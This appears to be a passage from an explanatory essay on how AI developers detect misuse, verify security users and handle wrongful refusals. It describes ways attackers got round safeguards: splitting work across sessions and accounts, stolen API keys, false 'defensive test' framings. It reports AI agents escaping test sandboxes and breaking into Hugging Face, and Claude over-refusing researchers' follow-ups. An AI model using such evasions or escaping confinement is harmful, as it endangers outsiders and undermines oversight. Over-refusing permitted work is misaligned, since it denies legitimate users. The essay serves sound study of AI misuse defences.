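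Claude was better at refusing openly harmful requests than at recognising the same work when it was split into pieces. It refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian who was building spying software, but the safeguards were less consistent when he spread the work over later, smaller sessions. In another case, an app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play. The conversations were harmful because those people believed they were talking to a human, which Claude's instructions did not reveal.

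The biology cases are the hardest to judge, because the users were working scientists and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. In two of the five cases, classifiers blocked the most dangerous work or confined it to weaker models. In the other three, the work went ahead largely unhindered. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical fields where the same research can lead to a medicine or a weapon.

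Anthropic banned the researchers in two of those cases for using Claude from countries it does not serve, so it did not have to decide what they meant to do with their toxin research. Location is much easier to establish than intent, but it is a crude substitute. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

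These accounts depend on what the developer noticed and chose to publish. Without the outside tip, the radio campaign might have stayed in Anthropic's records as ordinary journalism. Each developer also sees only its own service. The virologists' platform sent another company's model the requests that Claude would refuse, so a correct refusal by Claude may have led to the other company missing a request it should have refused.

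### Judging an account instead of a message

A company can gain evidence by looking at everything an account has done. In the earlier worked example, imitation reduced sensitivity from 2 to 0.5. If each message gives a sensitivity of 0.5 and the evidence in different messages is independent, judging n messages together gives a sensitivity of 0.5 × √n, so 16 messages would restore it to 2.

An attacker can undo this by sending each message from a different account, unless the company can link the accounts. The Iranian spread his work over 16 free accounts. The gain is also smaller in practice because messages from one user are not independent. If they all fit the same cover story, the later ones add less information than the first.

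To find patterns worth looking for, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that the most dangerous users now stood out by how they organised AI systems to carry out an attack, rather than by their technical skill, and it updated its classifiers accordingly. Because the sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught, a detector based on it will be best at finding attackers who behave like those already banned.

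Some attackers avoid a suspicious history by using someone else's account. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and related organisations using stolen API keys, which are codes that let software use a paying customer's account. Anthropic says the campaign lasted a month. The activist's requests were mixed with the owner's, so Anthropic could not judge him by the account's history. If a company blocks a stolen key, the customer who owns it may also lose service.

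Resellers obscure the evidence in a different way, by mixing many customers' requests in one account. One reseller's account in the biology cases served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days, so no single person's aims could explain its history. The virologists' platform also reached Claude through a service with "zero data retention", meaning the content of requests is not kept. Honest businesses want this for privacy, but it leaves investigators without the record they would need.

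Banning an account works only until the attacker gets another. According to Anthropic, people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train Alibaba's own models on them. When Anthropic banned those accounts, the group quickly moved to a second set. Another AI developer tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the developer reused the few that worked in a larger campaign. Goldwasser and colleagues also reused what worked, finding letters that a program misread and repeating them.

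Extra context can also count against honest users. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported complaints from security researchers in April that once Claude objected to something in a conversation, it might reject even a simple follow-up message, so they had to restart the session. A real attacker would benefit from losing the history.

### Asking users to prove who they are

OpenAI and Anthropic both let security professionals apply for fuller access. A verified group should contain a smaller share of attackers, so under the cost-weighted rule the company can demand stronger evidence before refusing a request from someone in that group. Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* describes a model for such users that refuses fewer requests and can help them examine compiled software for signs of malware.

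Ordinary users can still do a good deal of security work without applying for special access. Anthropic lets everyone use its general models to review code, find flaws in their own software and sort through security alerts, but it may interrupt work such as analysing malware or confirming that an attack on a known flaw works.

| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
| --- | --- | --- |
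| Applicants | Individuals and organisations, with three levels of access | Individuals and organisations |
| Proof | Photo ID or business registration | Government ID and other identity checks for individuals; details of the organisation and its defensive work |
| Further condition | The company must be able to keep the user's data | Individuals need a physical security key to log in |
| Limit on access | Ransomware development stays blocked | Access depends on the intended use and the assessed risk |

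Organisations that use Anthropic's programming interface or Enterprise plan can apply for any of the three levels, while customers on smaller plans are eligible for Defense Access. The application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excludes organisations with zero data retention so that Anthropic can keep checking what members do after approving them.

Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI has required individual members to use physical keys since 1 September 2026. A thief who steals a verified member's password can't log in without the key. Members without a key return to standard access.

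OpenAI also makes customers pay any third-party claims arising from use of the special access in breach of its terms, without the usual cap on their liability. A real security company with assets would take that risk seriously, but a front company set up by a spy agency could probably ignore it.

These checks would have made the 2025 disguise harder, because the spies would have needed a convincing company or someone else's verified account, not just a claim to work for a security firm. But a real security professional can also be an attacker. Anthropic describes a group of Chinese-speaking hackers that included a student who had interned at one security company and was applying for a job at another. A different attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that he had also extorted. Like a valid IFF answer, a real credential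 identifies its holder without revealing his intentions. OpenAI does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

Anthropic wants to take the same approach in biology. After the toxin cases, it judged that it could safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only to trusted users, and it said other developers had taken similar steps. The researchers in those cases really were scientists, so an identity check would not have exposed them as impostors. It would have revealed where they worked, and Anthropic would then have had to decide which institutions to trust.

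Verification also affects people who remain unverified. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help with risky security work, and 50 of them are attackers. If 800 of the 950 honest users join a verified programme and no attacker does, the share of attackers among unverified users rises from 5% to 25%. The company now has good reason to treat that group more strictly. The 150 honest users in it are worse off than if the programme did not exist, although they have done nothing suspicious.

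### The users who were refused

Some people lack trusted access because their application failed. A security researcher complained on OpenAI's forum, in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, that he had passed the identity check but still got a message that OpenAI could not verify him or that his account was ineligible. Anthropic had accepted him immediately. OpenAI's support staff told him they could not escalate the case. He suspected a bug, but OpenAI considers more than identity and warns that approval isn't automatic, so the complaint doesn't show whether the refusal was a mistake.

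Approved users have a clearer way to object to a particular block. In an email to a member of its programme, Anthropic (2026) provided a form for reporting suspected false alarms and said staff would review each block. The form helps only people who already have access and are willing to spend time filling it in.

Another complaint came from a defender who asked Claude Code about a worm, a self-spreading program, that was attacking Claude Code users. According to AppSec Santa (2026), the service blocked the question and pointed him to the verification programme. He needed to know which files the worm read and where it sent them, but an attacker copying the worm would want the same information. Helton compares these programmes to the checks banks run on their customers, in which unusual activity attracts extra scrutiny, an approach that works badly for security testers because their normal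 work looks unusual. He also wondered whether Anthropic's motive was safety or protection from lawsuits.

Appeals provide some figures on wrongful bans, although the figures are old and cover all kinds of misuse. In the second half of 2024, Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts, received 36,000 appeals and reversed 1,500 bans, or about 4 per cent of those appealed (Anthropic, 2025). If users who did not appeal were innocent at the same rate, Anthropic wrongly banned about 46,000 accounts, but the total would be only 1,500 if every innocent user appealed and won.

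The true number could lie outside that range too, because Anthropic decides the appeals itself. Even with an exact count, calculating a false-alarm rate would require the number of legitimate accounts. The figures also exclude people whose accounts stayed open but who could not get an answer. Someone who gives up after a refusal and uses another service may leave no sign that the refusal was wrong.

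### Giving everyone less

A company that can't tell attackers from legitimate users can still limit what an attacker gains from a disguise. One researcher in the 2026 biology cases exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu, but the classifiers on newer models had pushed him onto some of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic estimated that these gave him mainly clerical help, with some planning and analysis. The safeguards didn't reveal who he was or stop him from using Claude, but they made the failure to detect him less serious.

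A developer that lets anyone download its model can't monitor the people who run it on their own computers, ask them for identification or ban them. It has to build any protection into the model before release. For example, it could leave material about cyberattacks out of the training data, although users might be able to train the missing skill back in. Leaving it out would also make the model less useful to everyone, including defenders who want to test their own networks.

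The bluntest option is not to release a model at all. Anthropic took this option, pausing the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

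If a model becomes more capable and the classifiers do not improve, the company has to refuse more legitimate users. Eventually it would refuse so many that releasing the model is no longer worthwhile. The company had done something similar before. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said the company had held back its Mythos model for four months.

Some news reports confused the pause with a separate decision to postpone training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend). Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the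 release of its next AI model*).

Critics mostly objected that the company had not done enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants AI companies to pause their research and governments to negotiate an international slowdown. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay, not counting the release pause, would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's wider strategy encourages competitors to race towards more powerful AI and that its safety standards remain "woefully inadequate".

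After the espionage campaign, Anthropic justified continuing to release capable models by arguing that defenders need the same abilities as attackers. This is also an argument against the release pause, which withholds the new model from both groups while attackers can still use older models or other companies' models. Almost every case in Anthropic's September report involved models that were already generally available. The pause can therefore prevent only the extra harm a new model would add, though that harm may still be large if the model is much better at hacking.

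### When the AI system does the attacking

In all these cases, a person wanted to do harm and the AI system had to decide whether to help. In 2026, AI systems also attacked outsiders while their developers were testing them. CyberScoop reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their test environments, and that some hacked into real systems while pursuing an objective.

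The Batch's *Halloween 2026* (2026) describes one of these cases. In July, OpenAI gave AI agents a test in which they had to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a secret code. The agents were meant to be isolated, but around 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nothing in the account suggests the agents mistook Hugging Face for part of the test, so knowing it was real might not have stopped them.

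A model could also attack an outsider by mistake. Suppose its testers tell it that every target is simulated, not realizing that they have misconfigured the test and connected the model to the internet. If it then breaks into a real company, that is a false alarm, because the model mistook a bystander for a practice target. Like the Gettysburg's operators, who thought all the friendly jets had landed, it would have little reason to look for signs that it was wrong.

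An enemy could supply the same false cue on purpose. The spies of 2025 told Claude that their attacks were defensive tests. A model that easily believes it is in an exercise can be misled both by careless testers and by attackers posing as testers. Training it to disbelieve all such claims would make it less useful to honest testers. Instead, a model that sees signs of being in a real system could stop and ask for confirmation before it does anything irreversible. Unlike the Patriot crew in Kuwait, it would be in no danger while it waited. The confirmation would have to come from someone other than the user who gave the instruction, because a lying user would confirm the false story.
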